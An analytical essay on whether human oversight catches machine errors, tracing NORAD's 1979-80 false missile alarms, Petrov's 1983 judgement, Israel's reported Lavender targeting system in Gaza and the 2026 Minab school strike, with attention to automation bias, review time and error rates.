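On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, shows that NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Newspapers had wrongly reported that someone at NORAD loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

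The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and the officers could not tell from it alone that the attack was a simulation. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some satellite and radar data that did not pass through NORAD's computers, from sensors that were working normally and had detected nothing. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained this to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). He wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the discrepancies within 60 seconds, and that a conference of commanders judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

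NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that the alarm also nearly reached the president. By his account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken by a phone call reporting about 250 missiles, and a second call put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. One minute before he planned to call Carter, he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had reported no launches. Gates published this account in 1996, based on what Brzezinski had told him, so the details are somewhat uncertain. The National Security Archive has since put the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400.

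### June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

Seven months later, a faulty part produced two more alarms. US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated them and gave a detailed account in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

Early on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later, it showed more. SAC called NORAD, where officers had no sign of an attack, and sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. A little later, the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines.

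Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of a real attack, and the attacks shown differed from post to post. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the right people had recognised the error in two to three minutes.

A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment NORAD used to send messages caused the false alarm. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's officers could not see the mistake because they had no display of what they were sending.

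On 6 June, NORAD set off the alarm again when it ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. Some bomber crews started their engines a second time, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

Recognising an error did not immediately stop the response to it. On 3 June, the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of senior commanders, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the standard procedure for such a conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no attack and stayed in the air for several hours.

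In both the 1979 and June 1980 alarms, the computers gave false warnings even though the sensors were correct. But in October 1979, a radar itself raised a false alarm when it picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit and reported a missile launched from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call at four in the morning. He later told Brzezinski that it had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

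### September 1983: Petrov's doubt

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the watch officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when Oko, a new satellite system, reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

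In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for his doubt. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew that Oko was new, and he did not fully trust it. No other source had confirmed the launches, but this was weak evidence because Soviet ground radars could not detect missiles until they came over the horizon. Petrov had to report within minutes, before the radars could show whether the missiles were real. He later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

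Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is possible, but nobody can know. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation. But Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad.

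Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who call for a human in the loop on nuclear weapons presumably imagine someone like Petrov. But Petrov had a weaker basis for his decision than the American officers did. They could see that working sensors contradicted the display, while he had to decide mainly on whether the warning was plausible.

### Would an officer doubt a reliable system?

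One of Petrov's reasons disappears once a system has a long record of being right. Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose a new warning system gives a false alarm on one night in 100, a mature system does so on one night in 10,000, and both detect every real attack. Suppose also that the chance of an attack is one in 100,000 on a calm night and one in 1,000 on a night during a serious crisis. The table gives the chance that an alarm is real.

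| | New system | Mature system |
|---|---|---|
| Calm night | 0.1% | 9% |
| Serious crisis | 9% | 91% |

An officer who understood these numbers would doubt the alarm in three of the four cases. In the fourth, with the mature system in a crisis, he would believe it and be right about ten times in eleven. But the government has put him there to catch the false alarm, and he would pass that one on too. Horowitz worries that automation bias could lead a future Petrov to defer to the machine, but even an unbiased officer has good reason to defer to a machine that is nearly always right.

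Petrov's other main reason for doubting the alarm was that the attack looked too small. This kind of reasoning works only when an error looks odd. The random twos in the missile counts of June 1980 looked odd, but the simulated attack of November 1979 was designed to resemble a real one. When a mature system makes plausible errors, the officer needs evidence from a source outside that system.

Reliable systems also give people less practice in doubting them. In the 18 months to June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, along with 3,703 routine ones, so they were used to alarms that came to nothing. A more reliable system would have given them fewer such alarms, and Bainbridge's warning that skills fade with disuse applies to doubting alarms too. Experiments can partly show how other people would behave in Petrov's place, and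 one survey experiment uses a scenario modelled on his.

Too much doubt is also dangerous. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who dismissed the false data so well could have dealt with a real attack that began with false data. An enemy might also open with a few missiles aimed at command centres, which would look much like the attack Petrov thought too small to be real. Horowitz therefore suggests only that, in missile warning, it could help if people trusted a good algorithm slightly less than it deserved.

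### Near misses as proof of safety

After the 1979 alarm, Brown wrote in his memo to Carter that the events provided "considerable reassurance on all counts". In his covering note, Brzezinski wrote that Brown had concluded the system was "vindicated". Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the false information the machines produced.

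GAO, Congress's auditor, was more concerned. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), it concluded that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Four years later, it testified to Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study how managers make decisions, offered an explanation for the comforting view. A near miss is an event that avoided failure partly by chance. In one experiment, people rated the manager of a space mission more highly when luck had saved the mission than when the same decisions had led to failure. In another, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to choose a risky option. The near misses made the danger feel smaller, even though the odds had not changed.

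This only partly fits the reaction to the 1979 alarm. Brown had some reason to be reassured, because the sensor data did not match the display and officers noticed. The safeguard worked, and it would be unfair to attribute that to pure luck. Brown also told Carter that the incident caused him "real concern".

When Brown wrote in June 1980 that he was confident human safeguards "will catch all false alerts", he was inferring too much from a few successes. Between October 1979 and June 1980, four warnings were serious enough for a conference of senior commanders, who correctly concluded each time that there was no attack. Even if such a conference got one alarm in five wrong, it would still get four in a row right about 41% of the time.

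These alarms also came in peacetime. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or severe tension with Moscow, officials might have been jumpier and might have launched the bombers or done worse. Nobody can test this on the real system, and simulated crises are an imperfect substitute.

Brown made a second overconfident claim in 1979, writing that a new rule against connecting the test computer to the main system without advance warning had "eliminated" the possibility of another such incident. On 5 and 6 March 1980, test data twice entered the system as real, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). In one case, a radar computer matched a simulated target to a real one. In the other, an operator in Australia followed an incorrect instruction and put a switch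 in the wrong position.

Neither error repeated the exact failure of November. The new precautions also helped, because the officers concerned knew a test was under way, spotted both errors at once and put no forces on alert. But banning one route had not stopped test data from entering the system by others.

Officials did make more substantial changes. Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had been refused money for a separate test computer. Afterwards, it got a separate $16 million test facility. It also changed the format of its line-check messages and gave its officers a display of what they were sending. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Even so, GAO reported in 1985 that "the false events have not stopped".

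### When safeguards cause accidents

Researchers who study organisations have long disagreed about whether people should expect such a system to stay safe. High-reliability theorists, including Todd LaPorte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that had surprisingly few accidents. They attributed the low accident rates to constant training, leaders who put safety first, a willingness to learn from mistakes, and redundancy, meaning backups that keep working when another part fails.

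The American warning system was a good example of redundancy. Satellites detected heat and radars detected solid objects, so a natural event that set off a false alarm in one was unlikely to do so in the other. Key data also reached the command posts by more than one path, which exposed the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980.

Sagan challenged the high-reliability theorists in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near accidents with American nuclear weapons. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are "normal" in systems that are complex and tightly coupled (a failure in one part spreads quickly to others). Sagan thought adding safeguards could make a system less safe, because each one makes the system more complicated and can fail in unexpected ways.

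His most striking example comes from Greenland. In the 1960s, the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked or had broken down. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion that destroyed the radar would have looked very much like the start of a Soviet attack, so the bomber could have caused the kind of false alarm it was there to prevent.

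The June 1980 alarms had a similar origin. NORAD sent line-check messages so that the command posts would know their warning lines were working, and a faulty chip caused the alarms by changing zeros in those messages.

A shared fault can also defeat two safeguards that look independent. Suppose each of two sensors falsely reports an attack on one day in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will do so on the same day once in a million days. But if they share a computer that makes both report a false attack on one day in 10,000, they will both be wrong together about a hundred times as often. An officer who sees both sensors report an attack may think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

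Safeguards can also create risk. Brown explained to Carter that the United States had once kept armed bombers in the air constantly. Better warning allowed it to keep them on the ground, since they would have time to escape. But bombers on the ground are vulnerable, so SAC had to raise its alert on any sign of missiles, however doubtful. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his views, Bruce Blair, a former Air Force missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, saw a more dangerous version of this trade-off. In the late 1970s, planners adopted an option to launch American missiles while an attack was still under way, and he thought this weakened the earlier insistence on confirming the attack first.

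This trade may have been reasonable. Keeping bombers on the ground ended flights like the one that crashed at Thule, and starting a bomber's engines is much safer than flying it around Greenland with a hydrogen bomb aboard. But the change made the United States more dependent on its warning system.

High-reliability theory accounts well for how officers caught the errors, because they could check warnings against independent sensors. Sagan better explains where the errors came from and why the next one might come from a source nobody had guarded against. A weakness of his argument is that it relies heavily on accidents that could have happened but did not. High-reliability theorists rely on the absence of nuclear war, but we cannot tell how much of that was due to skill and how much to luck.

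### What governments have promised

American leaders promised during the Cold War that people, not machines, would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons (Hill and Gerras 2026). Several governments have since repeated that assurance with AI in mind.

| Promise | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Joint paper by France, the UK and the US, July 2022 | Human control of actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
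| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human in the loop for such actions when the president decides to start or end nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision |
| Trump and Xi, as Bessent described it, 2026 | A human "involved" before any major military operation |

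These promises are valuable because they rule out giving a computer the authority to launch by itself, the outcome most people fear, and establish some common ground between Washington and Beijing. Horowitz lists four countries that have made such a commitment. Russia is not among them, and the four have offered no way to check their promises. Horowitz points out that outsiders can't directly observe how much autonomy a system has.

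The agreements with China cover the decision to act, but not the warnings and analysis a leader would base it on. The two documents from 2022 go further, because "informing" a decision should include providing warning. But they don't define which actions are critical or what the person has to do.

A government could replace separate satellite and radar displays with software that combines their data into a single estimate of the chance of an attack. Officers would still assess the estimate, and the president would still decide. The government would have kept every promise in the table, but officers could no longer make the comparison that exposed the false alarm of November 1979. To protect this comparison, a promise would have to guarantee officers direct access to at least two sources of data that do not pass through the same software.

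Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, describe a similar problem in conventional war. When decisions arrive too quickly, people bundle many small recommendations and approve them all at once. They can still claim to be in the loop, but they know less about what they are approving. A president with one summary and a few minutes to respond would be in much the same position.

Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which people often call a "dead hand", may have kept a human in the loop. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it. According to the National Security Archive, it could have acted if, for example, the leadership was out of contact and nuclear weapons were exploding. A few officers in a deep bunker could then have launched rockets that transmitted the order to fire. These officers would have had the final say, but almost no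 way to check whether the system had assessed the situation correctly.

Horowitz proposes that countries agree to keep a human in the loop for nuclear launch even if they use AI to recognise patterns in early warning. Such an agreement seems worth having and is probably easier to negotiate than a ban on AI in warning, but it would leave the weakness in place. He therefore also wants operators to learn the limits of any algorithm they use. A particular problem is that developers would have to train the algorithm on simulated attacks, because there has never been a large missile attack to learn from. The false attack of 1979 was itself a simulation, and an algorithm trained on similar data might well have classified it as real.

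### Which states are likely to take the risk

Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, expects the danger to vary by country, depending mainly on a state's confidence in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that is confident it could retaliate gains little from a faster but less reliable system, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike has more reason to automate its warning, let local commanders launch on their own authority, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

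He suggests this could help explain why Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers, while senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might also be tempted. Authoritarian leaders could have another motive, since a machine will not disobey an order out of disloyalty.

Horowitz also gives reasons for optimism. Armed forces want their weapons to work, and leaders do not like to give up control over whether a war escalates. If AI could detect a launch sooner, a president might have more time to think. People may also learn from experience how much to trust the technology. He expects overconfidence at first, then too little trust, and finally trust that matches the technology's performance. The early period is the most dangerous, although he notes that not every technology follows this pattern.

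He acknowledges that the evidence is thin, because states have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems. The Soviet case supports him, since the Soviet Union built Perimeter largely because it feared a strike on its leadership. The American case is more mixed, because a country can be confident in its forces as a whole and still have to act quickly to save some of them. The United States had missile submarines that were hard to find, yet in 1980 its bomber crews still ran to their aircraft when a faulty chip caused a false alarm.

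AI could also weaken that confidence by helping an enemy track mobile missile launchers or submarines. A state that once felt secure might then feel it had to strike first. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon. Launchers can move after a drone finds them and before a missile arrives, and large numbers of underwater sensors are difficult to power and communicate with.

His argument concerns how much risk a state is willing to take, not how well it understands that risk. A secure state might reject automatic launch and still add AI to its warning system, assuming that officers would catch the errors. That would repeat Brown's mistake of 1980. But if the state expects its submarines to survive, it can wait to see whether any warheads land before it responds, and so discover that an alarm was false. A state that fears losing everything in the first half hour has to decide on the warning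 alone.

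## Lavender: approving targets in Gaza

Lavender is a decision-support system that reportedly picked out suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers have described having dozens of its names to approve in a day, with about 20 seconds for each, by one officer's account. By comparison, the officers who dismissed the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 had a few minutes to assess a single alarm. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the intelligence officers' account.

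### What the officers described

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) gave the fullest public account of the system. Yuval Abraham, a journalist in Jerusalem, published the investigation in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. His sources were six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

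By their account, Lavender learned which features known militants shared, then looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book that Abraham attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of features such a machine could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. The army set a cut-off score, and anyone above it became a potential target.

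In earlier wars, Israel had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and only after officers had cross-checked the evidence on each man. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such strikes. It had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it needed a way to identify them. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

For about two weeks, officers used Lavender's lists only as an aid. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the system had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. Because of that result, the army let officers adopt the lists without asking why the software had chosen a name or looking at the raw intelligence.

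The only remaining check was for an officer to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed wings of both groups have no women. He could do this by listening to a voice. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each name and had "zero added value as a human". Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", then sent an alert when the man entered his family's house, and the air force bombed the house, usually at night. Two sources said the army allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

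Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, but the 20 seconds comes mainly from B.'s description of his own work. The sources also disagree about how long the practice lasted. An officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants went on for only the first week or two. If he is right, it was nearly over by the time the army approved automatic use of the lists. Another source said the tracking programs took in everyone on Lavender's list only some weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. People who worked in different rooms could easily remember this differently, but the disagreement means nobody outside the army can say how many people died because of a Lavender score.

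### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF responded in a statement to The Guardian that Lavender "is not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It denied using any AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition, and its procedures require a separate assessment of each target's military advantage and expected civilian harm. In June 2024 the military added that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes", according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026).

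The dispute is partly about what the software did. A database can hold scores, so the Israeli military's use of the word "database" does not rule out that the software scored people. But its denial that any AI predicts who is a terrorist contradicts the officers' accounts. The denial is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his unit ranked the results and chose the threshold. He was talking about an operation in 2021, and he stressed that people make the final decision.

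The dispute about review is harder to settle because the IDF's reply describes what analysts are required to do, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if the directives existed but the target rooms did not follow them, although the officers say the short check was itself the procedure. The reply includes no figures for how long analysts spent on each name or how many they rejected.

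### What later reporting has added

Analysts outside the investigation have found the account plausible but can't check it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the evidence suggested the IDF had put speed ahead of accuracy, and that nobody could fully judge the claims unless the IDF opened its systems to scrutiny. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but it could not fully establish what data Lavender used.

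In a separate investigation of Israel's military AI, The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people, most of them anonymous, and obtained internal documents, according to Ynetnews. A summary by the fact-checking site Misbar (2025) says two former senior military leaders told the Post about an internal audit. The audit found that some of the AI systems for processing Arabic misunderstood important slang, and that the software's predictions were less accurate than a human officer's. The Post's reporting supports the general picture of fallible software and worried insiders, but it doesn't confirm the 90% or 20-second figures.

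In September 2026 the documentary NAZA, named after a Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, presented testimony from 24 anonymous insiders. Some of them described AI systems that identified large numbers of suspected low-ranking Hamas members, whom the army then bombed at home, according to News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026). But Abraham co-directed the film, which builds on his earlier articles, so it does not independently confirm them. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objected that the filmmakers neither verified the testimony independently nor asked the IDF to respond. It also pointed out that the 24 witnesses discuss different subjects, from targeting software to the burning of houses.

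Another objection is that intelligence officers do not decide on strikes. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* argues that the film treats early intelligence estimates as final decisions. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that the witnesses included people involved in final authorisation. B. said that a name he had approved still had to pass an assessment of collateral damage. That assessment could lead to the strike being cancelled and so save a family, but it would not reveal whether the man in the house had any connection to Hamas.

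### How volume empties a review

Two days into the war, the chief of staff told the Israeli cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay by Ben Daniel (2026), cites the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth for this exchange. If the account is accurate, approval was still limiting the bombing at that point, as a check is supposed to do. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

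Software had already made it much faster to find targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that Habsora, a sister system that marks buildings, produced 100 targets in a day during the 2021 operation, up from the army's previous 50 a year. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* cautions that his figures are for targets generated, not targets struck. But somebody has to approve each target, and generating targets faster doesn't speed up the checking.

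An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name can review 180 names an hour, compared with six at 10 minutes each. A list of 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at the faster rate and about 6,170 at the slower one. Twenty officers working ten hours a day would finish in roughly one day or one month, respectively. The same arithmetic applies to any campaign where speed is a priority, including the US strikes on Iran.

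These figures also suggest that the shortage of time was partly a choice. B. said that he checked dozens of names a day. If that means 50, he spent about 17 minutes a day on them, while ten-minute checks would have taken him a little over eight hours. Fifteen thousand targets in 35 days is about 430 a day, and twenty officers could clear 1,200 a day at ten minutes each. So ten-minute checks need not have slowed the bombing if the army could spare twenty people. But ten minutes may be far too little. The old process for a single senior commander was long and complicated. If it took five hours, for example, 430 targets a day would have needed about 215 officers.

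When time is short, reviewers tend to drop the slow checks, which are usually the ones that bring in information from outside the system. An officer can hear in seconds whether a voice is male, but finding out whose phone it is takes longer. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from a militant giving his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The voice check could not catch these mistakes because the new user was also male.

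Suppose that 100 names out of 1,000 are wrong, and that in 20 of those cases a woman now has the phone. A perfectly attentive officer who only listens to the voice would stop those 20 and approve the other 80 wrong names. Giving him ten minutes for each name would not help unless he also had something else useful to check.

The officers' trust grew with experience, much as Parasuraman and Manzey's review of automation complacency would predict. B. said that they checked more thoroughly at first and relaxed once the system was usually right. By B.'s account, the lighter checks became the protocol in Gaza, whereas people in the experiments the review covers relaxed without anyone telling them to.

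Superiors also wanted more names. B. said they shouted at his colleagues to bring more targets, and that on days without enough high scores the army attacked at a lower threshold. Another officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Careful reviewers are unwelcome under that kind of pressure, but they need not have delayed the attacks. One officer told Abraham that if a strike fell through they moved on, because another 36,000 targets were waiting. The army could have rejected thousands of doubtful names and still had plenty left.

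One of the officers defended the short checks by arguing that a senior commander is worth an analyst's time but a junior militant is not, and that in war nobody can build a full case against every target. Distinguishing by rank is sensible if all that matters is how much the army gains from a correct strike. But a mistaken strike on a house kills roughly the same family whatever rank the software gave the man. Since the army gains less from killing a junior militant and the harm from a mistake is about as great, his low rank seems a better argument for leaving him alone than for checking him less.

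B. offered a different defence, that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grieving people do make bad decisions, and nobody has published an error rate for officers choosing the same targets by hand in October 2023. The audit that the Post described is evidence against his view, although it examined other software and may not have compared it with grieving officers.

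### What a 10% error rate tells a commander

The sample check was reasonable, and several hundred names were enough to estimate the error rate. If 30 names in a random sample of 300 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 7% and 13%. For a list of 37,000 names, that means roughly 2,400 to 5,000 errors, with 3,700 as the best guess. A legal analysis for the Lieber Institute at West Point similarly concluded that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. These are estimates of wrongly listed names, not deaths, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list.

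But a commander could use the sample to judge only the list that the staff had drawn it from. When the army lowered the cut-off score, it added people with lower scores to the list, and a larger share of them were probably innocent than of the people already on it. The invented figures below show how quickly this can matter.

| Cut-off score | Names on the list | Wrong names | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
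| 90 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| 70 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 33% |

A commander who measured a 10% error rate at a cut-off of 90 and assumed it still applied at 70 would expect to approve 3,000 wrong names but would actually approve 10,000.

The population also changed as hundreds of thousands of people fled their homes and families lost phones, lent them or passed them on. If the software treats frequent changes of phone and address as suspicious, as the Unit 8200 commander's book proposed, war makes civilians look more like militants. So a sample from the second week would not show how accurate the system was in the sixth.

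The error rate also depends on what counted as correct. The staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers. B. took the 10% to mean people who were not in the military wing, which is a different test. If 270 names in a sample of 300 had some link to Hamas, but 30 of those were policemen or rescue workers, the error rate would be 10% by the first test and 20% by the second. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. B. also said that the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that the machine then produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel".

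The share of strikes that hit a militant can be lower than the share of names that are correct, because targets can move before the bombing. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved to another house by 3 a.m., when the air force bombed his home with two other families in the building. If 90% of names are right, and the right man is still there in 80% of strikes (again an invented number), 72% of strikes hit a militant. A strike that kills the right man along with 15 of his relatives and neighbours still counts as a success for Lavender.

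The army could have discovered most of this by checking the results of its strikes. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after a strike whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped this step for junior targets to save time, so they often did not know whether they had killed the target. The IDF says that commanders assess proportionality on the information they have before a strike and not on its results, as the law requires. That is a fair rule for judging a past decision, but a commander who never learns the results will have no better information for the next one.

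### Overconfidence or accepted risk

If the commanders went ahead knowing that about one name in ten was wrong and that a 20-second check would miss nearly all the wrong names, they were not overconfident in human control. Much of the testimony supports this reading. Abraham's sources said that the army knew its minimal supervision would not discover the faults. One said that "mistakes were treated statistically", and the officer who defended the short checks said that they were willing to accept the margin of error.

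Critics of the war also tend to prefer this explanation. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* stresses that officers signed off on strikes knowing that Lavender misidentified people. In *'NAZA'*, Abraham and Szor (2026) call the killing of civilians calculated and intentional, and Abraham has said that their film is not about mistakes. On this view, human control worked in the sense that the system did what the people in charge wanted.

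Accepted risk can't be the whole explanation, however, because a commander can knowingly accept a 10% error rate without realizing that it rises to 33% after the threshold drops. According to Misbar's summary of the Post investigation, an analyst could look up the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders did not know whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. A general who assumes that an analyst built the case against a target will overestimate how much it was checked, even if the analyst does not. If the officers' account is right, anyone who believed the public assurance of independent verification was also overconfident, whatever the army knew.

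Accounts from six officers can't show what most commanders believed, and even an experiment like the one with 2,015 Israeli personnel can show only how people respond to a scenario. The army's own records would be much better evidence.

| Record | What would suggest overconfidence | What would suggest accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
| The order approving automatic use of the lists | It assumes that officers will catch most wrong names | It estimates how many wrong names will get through |
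| Checks after the cut-off score changed | Planners went on using the old 10% | Planners had a new, higher figure and continued |
| Logs of review times and rejections | Commanders never saw them and believed the reviews were thorough | Commanders saw them and left the procedure alone |
| Reactions to a strike on the wrong person | Surprise, followed by stricter checks | A note that such losses were within the expected margin |

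If analysts examined every target independently, as the IDF says, the same logs would show reviews much longer than 20 seconds and a fair number of rejected names.

The hardest case to classify is a commander who does not know the error rate because he has stopped asking. The decision to drop the checks after strikes appears to be such a case. The commander may sincerely believe that the error rate is still 10%. His belief is overconfident in that it is wrong, but he chose not to collect the evidence that would have corrected it.

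A commander who is mistaken about his reviewers might change the procedure if someone audited a few hundred approved names and showed him the result. If he already knows what the audit would show, stopping the strike would require a rule that forbids it and a superior willing to enforce that rule.

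## The Minab school strike and the Maven targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a southern Iranian city of about 76,000 people. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that the Americans who handled the target were highly confident that the building belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). By contrast, the officers who described Lavender said their army knew that roughly one in ten of its names was wrong.

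US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, ordered an investigation, but the Pentagon has not published the results. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, by Bloomberg reporters in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of them. The reporters interviewed officials who took part in the inquiry and more than two dozen other people who explained targeting procedures or gave background. All of them asked for anonymity, and the officials said they could share only limited information. Many later articles draw on Bloomberg's account, so they do not confirm it independently.

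### The strike and its death toll

The school stood on land that had once been part of an IRGC naval base, fewer than 100 yards from the present base. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, officials told Bloomberg. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible, as Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, recall. President Trump nevertheless said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us." In November, the United States had still not directly accepted responsibility, according to CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?*

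Estimates of the death toll vary. Bloomberg gave different figures in its main account and in an earlier article in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives two more figures, and *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives another.

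| Who gave the figure | Total killed | Children | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, main account | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |
| Bloomberg, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 | Los Angeles Times |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 | Straight Arrow News |
| Iranian state media | At least 182, including 14 teachers | At least 168 | Straight Arrow News |
| UN and Iranian officials, March | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 | Livingstone |
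| Iranian officials, July | More than 175 children and teachers | Not given separately | Stewart and Ali |
| Iranian media, November | Roughly 170 | Most of the dead | CBS News |

The number 168 appears once as the total and once as the number of children, so somebody may have confused the two. Common Dreams' *'A Threat to the Constitution'* (2026) quotes the most detailed breakdown, from Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican critic of the war: 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents who were trying to get their children out, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a teacher's unborn child. That adds up to 156, which matches Amnesty's total. In March, an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed the government's figures (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026).

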